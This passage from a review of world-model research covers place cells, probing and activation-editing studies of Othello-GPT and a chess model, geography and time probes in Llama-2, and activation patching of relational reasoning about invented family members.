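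Bennett and colleagues also estimated how far into the future the cells' predictions extend. The best discount factor was about 0.995 for the subiculum and 0.9 for CA1. At roughly ten steps a second, these correspond to about 20 seconds and one second. A prediction only one second ahead is nearly the same as the animal's present position, so the two theories are hard to tell apart in CA1 with such a test. The model also takes place cells as its input and doesn't explain how they arise. The results are good evidence that the subiculum adds predictions to information about place, but they don't show that place cells themselves encode predictions.

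Cells that respond to reward provide stronger evidence of prediction in the hippocampus. In *Predictive Coding of Reward in the Hippocampus*, Yaghoubi, Brandon and colleagues followed individual cells over several weeks. Cells that at first fired at the reward began to fire earlier, while the animal was approaching it or choosing where to go. A fixed map of the surroundings would not explain this shift.

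Other recordings fit a geometric map better. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* examines replay, in which place cells fire in sequence as if the animal were travelling through places away from its current location. After an animal discovered a new landmark, replay was followed by new firing fields some distance from the landmark. When the landmark moved, a new field formed at the same distance and direction from its new position. A table of expected visits, filled in one move at a time, would not obviously produce this. But the researchers regard the two theories as compatible. They suggest that the hippocampus may first assemble a map from familiar parts, such as walls and landmarks, and later adjust it to the animal's habits, perhaps by building a successor representation.

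## Othello-GPT: a board position inside a model of move sequences

Neuroscientists decode a rat's position from its place cells. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game Othello, and similarly tried to decode the board position from its hidden states.

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same player. The player then flips the trapped discs, which changes their colour. Discs are never moved or removed, but they may be flipped many times. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but one has to work out all the flips to know the colours.

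Before Othello-GPT, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) tested transformers trained on chess games by prompting them in chess notation and checking their predictions against the position. The models seemed to keep track of the board, but the evidence was behavioural, like Tolman's, because nobody had looked for a representation of the board inside them.

### Learning legal moves from transcripts

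Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each of its hidden states contains 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. These tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. The parameters started at random values, and the training loss measured only how well the model predicted the next move.

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on about 110,000 games between strong human players and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. The random games contain no strategy, so a model predicts them best by giving every legal move the same probability. On new games, the most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the model trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the one trained on human games, and 93 per cent for an untrained model.

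The researchers tested whether the model had simply memorised its training games. Othello has only four possible opening moves, so they trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with one of them, C5, then included games with that opening in the test. This copy's most probable move was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, so memorised transcripts can't explain its performance.

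### Reading the board from the hidden states

Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and nonlinear probes with one intermediate layer. For comparison, they also trained probes on an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
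|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about half the time. The random network does better than that because some information about the moves passes through it even without training. It is the baseline for judging the trained network, much as the control rats that spent their nights in a plain corridor were the baseline for those that explored the maze. With a nonlinear probe, the trained network does much better than this baseline. Its error rate of 1.7 per cent is about one wrong square per board.

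### Changing one square

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with a story. You are playing Othello and hear calls that are nearly always legal moves in your game. Then you find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board exactly. The match suggests that whoever is calling uses the seeds to keep track of the game, but the calls might have some other basis. You could test this by swapping one seed for the other sort and listening for a different call.

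Li and colleagues did the equivalent with Othello-GPT:

1. They gave the model the beginning of a game and let it compute as far as one of the middle layers.
2. They used the nonlinear probe to read the board from the hidden state at the last move.
3. They chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and worked out which moves would be legal if that disc were black.
4. They adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe read the altered board.
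5. They let the model compute the next layer, repeated the adjustment there, and continued in this way to the last layer.
6. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

Each adjustment in step 4 follows the rule

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the hidden state, L is the probe's loss when the altered board counts as the correct answer, and α sets the size of the step. The formula is the same kind used in training, but it changes the hidden state instead of the weights. Step 5 is necessary because later layers also use hidden states from earlier moves, which still reflect the real game. After a single adjustment, the next layer tended to change the disc back.

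The researchers scored a prediction by taking the model's top moves, as many as there were legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each illegal move on this list and for each legal move missing from it. For example, if the altered board allows eight moves and the model's top eight include seven of them and one illegal move, the prediction has two errors.

Without the adjustment, the model averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board, because it was still predicting moves for the real one. With the adjustment, the average fell to 0.12. If the adjustment had merely disrupted the model, the model would have predicted more illegal moves, and its predictions would not have matched one particular altered board.

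Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play. In Othello, for example, every disc must touch another. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No sequence of legal moves leads to such a board, so the model can't have learned from its training games which moves should follow. It must have computed them from the contents of the squares.

This resembles the experiment in which researchers stimulated a mouse's place cells, but the mouse's extra licking could also have been a response to a reward signal. With Othello-GPT, it is hard to think of anything other than a disc's colour that would change exactly the right set of legal moves.

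The same method can show which squares matter for a given move. In the model trained on random games, changing a square usually affected a move's probability only if the square helped make the move legal. In the model trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if the model had learned some strategy.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes had done badly, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the difficulty came from the choice of labels. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe on the same model classified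 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent when the labels were "black" and "white".

The labels make sense for this model because it predicts moves for both players in turn. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and the rules are the same for both colours.

An example shows why a linear probe fails with the wrong labels. Suppose the hidden state contains a number a that is +1 if a square holds "my" disc and −1 if it holds "yours", and a number t that is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The probe has weights w and v and a constant b.

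| Disc | Player to move | a | t | Probe's score for "black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | b + w + v |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | b − w − v |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | b − w + v |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | b + w − v |

To detect black discs, a linear probe must give a positive score in the first two rows and a negative score in the last two. But each pair of scores adds up to 2b, which can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can multiply a by t, which gives +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. A linear probe can detect "mine" from a alone.

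With the right labels, editing the board also became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated small steps with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + α · p

Here p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. They also tried erasing discs, which Li and colleagues had not done. The table shows the average number of errors.

| Edit | No change to hidden state | Repeated small steps | Adding one vector |
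|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Othello-GPT's attention heads, the components a transformer uses to fetch information from earlier in a sequence, support the same interpretation. Some heads fetch information only from the moves of the player about to move, and others only from the opponent's moves, so each of these heads switches from one colour's moves to the other's when the turn changes.

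Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. People looking at an Othello board naturally label the discs black and white, but the model was trained only on sequences of moves. If researchers had tried only linear probes for black and white, they could easily have concluded that Othello-GPT doesn't represent the board. A failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is missing, for much the same reason that a rat's failure in the sunburst maze is weak evidence that it has no map.

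*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer trained on Sudoku, whose hidden states are organised by the groups of cells that the puzzle's rules constrain rather than by individual cells. A researcher who looked only for one feature per cell would again have been looking for the wrong features.

### When a successful probe misleads

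A powerful probe may also succeed by computing the property itself, if the hidden state preserves enough of the input. Its success would then be weak evidence that the model represents the property.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They used probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of an earlier language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because these labels have no connection with language, the probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. The measure they proposed is

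selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one intermediate layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the nonlinear one could have achieved nearly the same result by memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that, because of its low selectivity, we can't tell whether it did.

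The results from an Othello-GPT network with random weights are some evidence that the nonlinear probe doesn't compute the board from the moves itself. If it could, it should have done much better than the linear probe on that network too, but it was barely better. The comparison isn't perfect, because training may make the moves easier to recover from the hidden states, so the probe could compute the board more easily from the trained network.

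Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a baseline that doesn't use the model at all. Classifiers received a description of the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, together with how long ago each disc was placed. They could then guess the real board with about 80 per cent accuracy. Only accuracy above this level is evidence that the model has worked out the flips. Garg's measure is the share of the remaining gap that a probe closes:

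share = (probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

| Probe | Accuracy | Baseline | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 74% | 80% | None |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 99% | 81% | 92% |

The first probe is less accurate than simply assuming that every disc keeps the colour it had when it was placed. A nonlinear probe can probably do better than the middle figure, because Garg trained on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe, with 98.3 per cent accuracy, would close about nine tenths of the gap. The result for "mine" and "yours" leaves little doubt that the hidden states contain the effects of the flips.

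### A readable board that does nothing

A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, you might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a similar result in smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Even a model with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes could read "mine" and "yours" from one-layer models about as well as from the first layer of the full model, where they classified 91 per cent of squares correctly.

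The researchers tested whether the models used this board by considering two possible next moves from the same position. They gave a model the second move but changed its hidden state so that the probe decoded the board that would have followed the first. If the model used the board, its predictions should then have resembled those it would make after the first move. This happened in a model with four layers and one head, with results similar to those for the full eight-layer model, but not in one-layer models.

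The one-layer result is less strange than it sounds, because the probe reads the hidden state after the model's only layer. Only the final step that turns this state into probabilities remains, so little of the model is left to use a board. At 91 per cent accuracy, the decoded board would also have about six wrong squares. A failed edit is only moderately good evidence that a model doesn't use some information, since the edit itself may have been poor.

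But the full model shows the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. The last two layers are among those where probes read the board best, yet changing the board there had no effect on the model's predictions. The changes worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model has finished using the board before the last layers. We therefore can't tell from even a nearly perfect probe where the model uses a representation, or whether it uses it at all.

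### A board built from many small rules

None of these experiments explains how the model computes the board from a list of moves. A person would replay the game and update the board after every move. A transformer can't do this for a long game, because the early layers at each move have no access to the board completed in a late layer at the previous move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

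In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* proposed that the model relies on many local rules. For example, when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, a single neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong, because a row of occupied squares doesn't guarantee that any discs were trapped, but later layers usually correct the error. The rule applies only to these squares, so the same pattern one row down needs a separate rule.

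The model seems to choose its moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that can make a move legal. In three of the later layers, individual neurons respond to about three quarters of these patterns almost without error. Switching off a typical neuron of this kind in the middle layers lowers the probability of the move that its pattern makes legal by about 1.5 per cent and hardly affects other moves. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, whatever they were. This also helps to predict legal moves because corners, for example, are never legal in the first few moves.

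The local rules mostly describe how the model builds and uses its board, although people sometimes treat them as an alternative to a world model. Many of the rules are about the contents of squares, and the edits work because later parts of the model respond to the board that earlier parts have built. A real alternative would compute the legal moves directly from the list of moves, without representing the board.

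They do matter for the other part of a world model, which is how states change. A human player knows one rule for flipping discs and applies it everywhere. Othello-GPT seems to use many special-case rules that together give nearly the same results, and it could fail in a position where those rules don't fit. This may be a sensible solution for a network of this design. In the discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, one contributor thinks the model may already be close to the best its architecture allows.

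Other evidence suggests that the model sometimes predicts legal moves without using the full board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, even when they required only the squares that make those moves legal to be correct. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a few shortcuts may be enough. But editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, the predictions averaged 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The model probably uses both shortcuts and the board.

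*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) presents a more serious challenge. In its experiment, a model trained to predict moves in a million games was trained further to output the whole board. The model often produced only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves, and tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves as alike. This resembles Tolman's strip map, which holds little beyond what the usual task requires.

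The finding is hard to reconcile with a probe that reads 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. But Othello-GPT was trained on 20 times as many games, and a probe can pick out information that a model doesn't readily use for a new task. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) recommends that researchers stop looking for a single, self-contained world model and study the various ways in which a network keeps track of its situation. That advice suits Othello-GPT, which seems to combine a representation of the board with shortcuts that don't depend on it.

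### A chess model trained on human games

Othello-GPT's best results come from training on random games, which are unlike most data people produce. Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried their methods on the version trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this version had too few games to learn from, and turned to chess, for which many more games are available.

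Karvonen trained two models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models received each game as a string of characters in standard chess notation and learned to predict the next character. The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Memorization can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

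Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. They were right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for probes on a network with random weights. As in the Othello work, Karvonen labelled the pieces relative to the player whose turn it was, training separate probes for White's moves and Black's.

For the intervention, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the hidden state, leaving the text of the game unchanged. He then checked whether the model's next moves would be legal if the piece were gone. Without the edit, 41 per cent were legal, and with it, 92 per cent were.

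This is a somewhat easier test than the one in Othello. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece, so the model could have improved greatly just by not moving it. But the edited model also seemed to treat the square as empty. Only 85 per cent of its moves were legal on the real board, where the piece still stood, because it sometimes moved other pieces onto that square. The edit was also imprecise, since the probe's picture of the other pawns became less distinct after Karvonen removed one pawn.

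Human games, unlike random ones, vary in the players' skill. The transcripts didn't include ratings, but knowing that a player is strong makes their next move easier to predict. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for a probe on a random network.

Karvonen then added a vector for high skill to the larger model. In games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate rose from 17 to 43 per cent. In normal games it rose only from 70 to 72 per cent, but subtracting the vector cut it to 12 per cent. Perhaps the model had been predicting weak moves after the random openings because they resembled the play of weak players. If so, it had already learned to play better than it usually did in such games, and Karvonen improved its performance without teaching it anything new about chess.

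### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Roughly half of the moves the models predicted were illegal after training on 2,000 random games, but fewer than one in a thousand were after training on the full set of about 20 million. Models already trained on ordinary text usually did worse than those trained from scratch, at least on smaller sets of games.

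The models failed more often when asked for two moves in a row. Even when trained on all the random games, the models that started from scratch failed in 3 to 5 per cent of cases, far more than would be expected from independent errors on each move at a rate below 0.1 per cent. Models trained on human games failed in more than 20 per cent of cases.

Yuan and Søgaard tested whether a linear transformation could align one model's hidden states with another's, instead of using probes. The match was often very close, and they consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided. That seems too generous, because they compared the last layers, where all the models are preparing to predict the same moves. The hidden states might match because the models agree about the moves, rather than because they represent the board in the same way. The close match is reassuring,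 but showing that a model uses the board requires editing its hidden states and checking whether its predictions change accordingly.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked instead at how moves depend on one another. For example, a move may be legal only because an earlier move flipped a particular disc. They took a model trained on human games, gave it random legal games unlike any in its training, and tried to recover these dependencies from its attention heads. The model was more likely to predict a legal move when the heads showed a clear pattern of dependencies. Difficult positions could explain this correlation, since they could both make the pattern less clear and make the model more likely to predict an illegal move.

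In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on a mixture of games from ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and players may move next to any of their own discs. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards, depending on the rules.

These models largely shared one internal board across both games. When the researchers edited the board in one game with vectors from a probe trained on the other, the edit worked nearly as well as with the matching probe. A third variant kept the same rules but scrambled the tokens for the squares. The probes for the two versions at first looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After a rotation of the hidden states, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68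 for random probes given the same treatment.

Chawla and colleagues also found a signal in the model's middle layers that indicated which game it was playing. When the opening moves were legal in both games, changing this signal changed which rules the model followed. So in these models, the representation of the board is at least partly separate from the rules that act on it.

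## Geography and family relations in models trained on text

Othello-GPT learned only from lists of Othello moves, and researchers knew the correct board at every point. A language model learns from text about nearly everything, and nobody can write down the full state of the world that the text describes. Researchers therefore choose a property they can check, such as where a place is or who someone's mother is.

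### A map of the world from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected six sets of names with known locations or dates, fitted linear probes using some of the names, and tested the probes on the rest.

They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores about 0. The table gives the results for the largest model.

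| Names | Number | Property | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.89 | 0.88 |
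| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so whatever the hidden states contain about place and time is in a linear form. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the place's name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

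Gurnee and Tegmark realised that a probe could produce this map even if the model didn't have one. If the hidden state only indicated which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn to add 46 degrees of latitude for France and 14 for Senegal. It would then put every French town in the middle of France, using coordinates stored in the probe rather than in the model.

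To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. For each place, they calculated the fraction of predictions for other places that fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the average was 0.07 when the country was included in the fitting and 0.16 when it was left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. This is better than they could do if the model stored only each place's country, but the model could also have labels for regions that cross borders, such as Scandinavia or the tropics. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence. Within New York, leaving out a borough raised the figure to 0.43, which is close to chance.

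They also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they gave the model a title and its creator followed by "was written in 19", they could change the predicted decade by fixing this neuron at different values.

In another test, they set a location-related neuron to zero. In a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on the word "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its original value. Zeroing a second location-related neuron made the model worse at predicting the climate codes of tropical towns. These examples come from the sentences where the loss rose most, so the typical effect is smaller. They are good evidence that the model uses the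 neurons for some geographical predictions, but zeroing a neuron that only signalled "somewhere in Europe" could have the same effect on the Etna sentence.

### Geography in the statistics of text

Texts that mention Lyon are more likely to mention Grenoble than Osaka, and they share many words with other texts about France. A model that recorded only which words appear near each other might therefore yield a map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, notes that researchers had recovered the relative locations of cities from word statistics by 2009. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that this work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, but they did not try such methods on the places they studied.

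Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics should produce a map that a linear probe can read. They assume that how often two place names appear together depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

Here P(i) is the frequency of name i, P(i, j) is how often i and j appear near each other, and C is some function of distance.

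Suppose three towns are evenly spaced along a railway, and each has an association score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with a neighbouring town and 0.25 with the town at the other end of the line. A word-embedding model, which gives every word one fixed vector, learns vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce such scores. After we subtract the average of the three vectors, the towns lie at −0.61, 0 and 0.61 along the direction in which the vectors vary most. They are in the right order and evenly spaced, though the model had no coordinates to learn from. With more towns, the vectors follow waves instead of a straight line, but a linear probe can combine several waves to recover each town's position.

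Word vectors can capture how two names are related even if the names never appear together. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that named two months, and the months still formed a circle in the vectors. Many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, also depend on the season, and they are enough to keep the months in order.

Barenholtz tested the objection on the same places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark used. The simplest method averaged the fixed vectors of the words in each name. Another used a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so Paris in Texas and Paris in France have different vectors. Neither method runs the name through a network. The table compares them with two language models, using only names that have an article vector.

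| Source of the vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

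The article vectors score about as well as Pythia on location and nearly as well as Llama-2 on year of death. The comparison favors the vectors somewhat, because they already distinguish between places with the same name and come from Wikipedia, as does the list of places. Pythia's typical error on places is only half that of the article vectors, yet its R² is about the same, so it must make some very large errors, which R² weights heavily.

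A more serious problem for the map is that a high R² can't show that a model represents anything finer than a place's country or a historical figure's century. Barenholtz calculated that someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed the average location of places there, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. For historical figures, knowing the century is enough for a nearly perfect score.

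Within a country, predictions from Llama-2 had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude, though the correlations for averaged word vectors were barely above zero. The Llama-2 correlations probably understate how much information the model contains about geography within countries. When Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that a linear method could predict from the country, and fitted a new probe to what was left, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe was presumably fitted mainly to get countries right, because that reduces total error most. For historical figures, the correlation within centuries was only about 0.1 either way, so the evidence for a detailed timeline of the distant past is much weaker.

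Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the data used to fit the probe, and every method then did worse than guessing the average location. This is a harsh test, since a probe fitted without any American places has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside the range it was fitted on. Still, the result suggests that the probe supplies much of the map's overall layout.

Barenholtz concludes that probe scores alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, but does not claim that language models lack world models. The contrast between world representations and word associations can also be overstated.

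Language models learn geography only from text, and the word associations in that text result largely from where places are. A representation learned from these associations could still be a map if the model used it as one.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, use such information. They shifted the hidden states of city names so that a probe read coordinates closer to the true ones or farther away. The models got better at predicting words such as the city's country when the coordinates were closer, and worse when they were farther away. The harm is weak evidence, because almost any disturbance can make a model worse. The improvement is more informative, but *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) quotes Chen and colleagues as conceding that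 the extra spatial information "didn't help much with the prediction", which they suspected was because the model was already doing about as well as it could. A test closer to the one on Othello-GPT would move a city to a chosen wrong location and check whether the model's predictions about its neighbours, climate and language all changed to match.

### Splicing two prompts together

Invented names avoid much of the problem with word associations, because no text has placed them anywhere. Qin and colleagues gave language models two statements about three people or things and asked about a relation the statements didn't give. For example, if Alice has a daughter Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol, is Alice Carol's grandmother?

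The researchers tested 11 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in 14 settings. These included family trees, comparisons of age and height, compass directions, genes that activate or repress one another, and variables that are equal or unequal. The prompts contained instructions but no worked examples. Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings. They did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced ordinary names, so they couldn't have relied on what their training texts contained about names such as Alice or Carol.

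To find out how the models store the relations, Qin and colleagues extended a method called activation patching. Millière and Buckner illustrate the basic version with two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". A researcher saves the internal states from the first prompt and copies one of them into the model while it processes the second. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the copied state carries information that the model uses.

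Qin and colleagues saved the hidden states for every token in the two statements, at every layer, and combined states from different prompts into what they call a mosaic. They then asked the model a question while holding the mosaic fixed. The model could access the statements only through these states, so its answers show which relations the mosaic contains.

In the first experiment, one prompt was about Alice, Beth and Carol, and the other was about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the states for the first mention of Beth with those for the first mention of Eve. If the model had attached a tag such as "has mother Daisy" to Eve, it should have named Daisy as Eve's mother, but it named Alice.

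The model also named Carol as Eve's daughter. This is more surprising, because simply substituting words would give "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which leaves Eve without a daughter. Eve had apparently taken Beth's place in the whole family. Asked for Alice's daughter, the model divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names now belonged to the same place in the tree. Exchanging the position signals of two names hardly changed the model's answers, which suggests that it was not just tracking word order.

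Qin and colleagues conclude that the models represent the structure of the family separately from the names. They found the same pattern in every setting and model, provided the model could do the task.

### Exchanging roles by addition

The next experiment asked how a model joins a name to a role. The simplest possibility is that it adds two vectors:

hidden state ≈ vector for the name + vector for the role

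If so, moving a person from one role to another should change the hidden state by the same amount whoever the person is. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with (0, 1) for the grandmother's role, (4, 0) for the granddaughter's role and (2, 5) for Daisy's name. Adding the name to each role gives Daisy a hidden state of (2, 6) as a grandmother and (6, 5) as a granddaughter. Subtracting the first from the second cancels her name and leaves (4, −1), which Qin and colleagues call a role-swap vector.

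If Alice's name is represented by (1, 2), her state as a grandmother is (1, 3). Adding the role-swap vector gives (5, 2), her state as a granddaughter. Subtracting the same vector from Carol's state would make Carol the grandmother.

The real experiment worked the same way. The researchers measured the vector using two prompts that put the same person in a different role in each. In a third prompt, they added the vector to the model's representation of the first person and subtracted it from that of the last. The models mostly answered as if the two people had exchanged roles. The main exceptions were in ordering tasks, such as those about compass directions. Qin and colleagues suspect that in these tasks the tokens after a name hold a second copy of the information, which the edit did not change.

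### A memory that works in one direction

A transformer fetches information from earlier tokens using vectors called keys, which determine which tokens it fetches from, and vectors called values, which contain what it fetches. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model would have to go from Beth's name to her role, then to her mother's role, and then to her mother's name. Qin and colleagues expected it to use one set of key–value pairs for the first step and another for the last.

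To find these pairs, they replaced keys and values one by one with averages over many prompts with different names, which erased the information about particular names. The model they studied most closely, Gemma with 27 billion parameters, could still answer when only about 1 per cent of the keys and values kept that information.

They then planted a false memory by replacing the values for Alice with those for Daisy in the pairs that lead from a role to a name. The model now answered Daisy when asked for Beth's mother, but still answered Beth when asked for Alice's daughter.

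No family tree is consistent with both answers. The model resembles an atlas with two indexes, one for finding a place from its name and one for finding a name from its place, and the researchers had altered only the second. This explains the contradiction without supposing that the model stores two different families. On a paper map, by contrast, a changed label is there however the reader finds it.

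Other pairs could probably have served the same function as the edited ones. At some stages of the search, the model could answer using either the pairs the researchers had kept or the ones they had erased. This duplication may explain why similar edits sometimes had unexpected effects in comparisons of speed and compass directions.

### Stored links or coordinates

None of this determines how the model relates Alice to Carol. It might store two links, from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, and combine them only when a question requires it. Or it might give each person a position as it processes the prompt, much as an animal using path integration keeps a running total of its movements. It could then compare Alice's and Carol's positions directly.

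*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to read relations such as "above" and "left" from sentences about two objects. The probes were highly accurate from an early layer onward. But a model could pass this test by storing either a link labelled "left" or the positions of the two objects, so the probes may not distinguish between these possibilities.

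Qin and colleagues therefore used two prompts that differ only in the first relation. If we count generations from Alice, the prompts give the following positions:

| Prompt | Alice | Beth | Carol | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol | 0 | −1 | −2 | granddaughter |
| Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol | 0 | +1 | 0 | sister |

The researchers copied the states for "has daughter Carol", the last part of the second prompt, into the first prompt. If Carol's states contain her position, the 0 carries over and the model should identify her as Alice's sister. If they contain only a link to Beth, the model should combine it with the first prompt's link from Alice to Beth and still identify Carol as Alice's granddaughter.

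The models generally treated Carol as the granddaughter. The result was similar across models and settings, including the settings about age and compass directions, where positions on a single line would have been an obvious way to store the information. So the models seem mostly to store relations they have just been given as links, and to combine those links on demand.

The clearest exceptions were in family trees. When the researchers reversed the experiment and put Carol's states from the first prompt into the second, Carol would be Alice's sister if the model followed the links and the granddaughter if it followed the positions. Gemma's answers to two questions about the same mosaic fitted the positions, but its answers to another fitted the links. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also departed from the usual pattern in the original version of the experiment.

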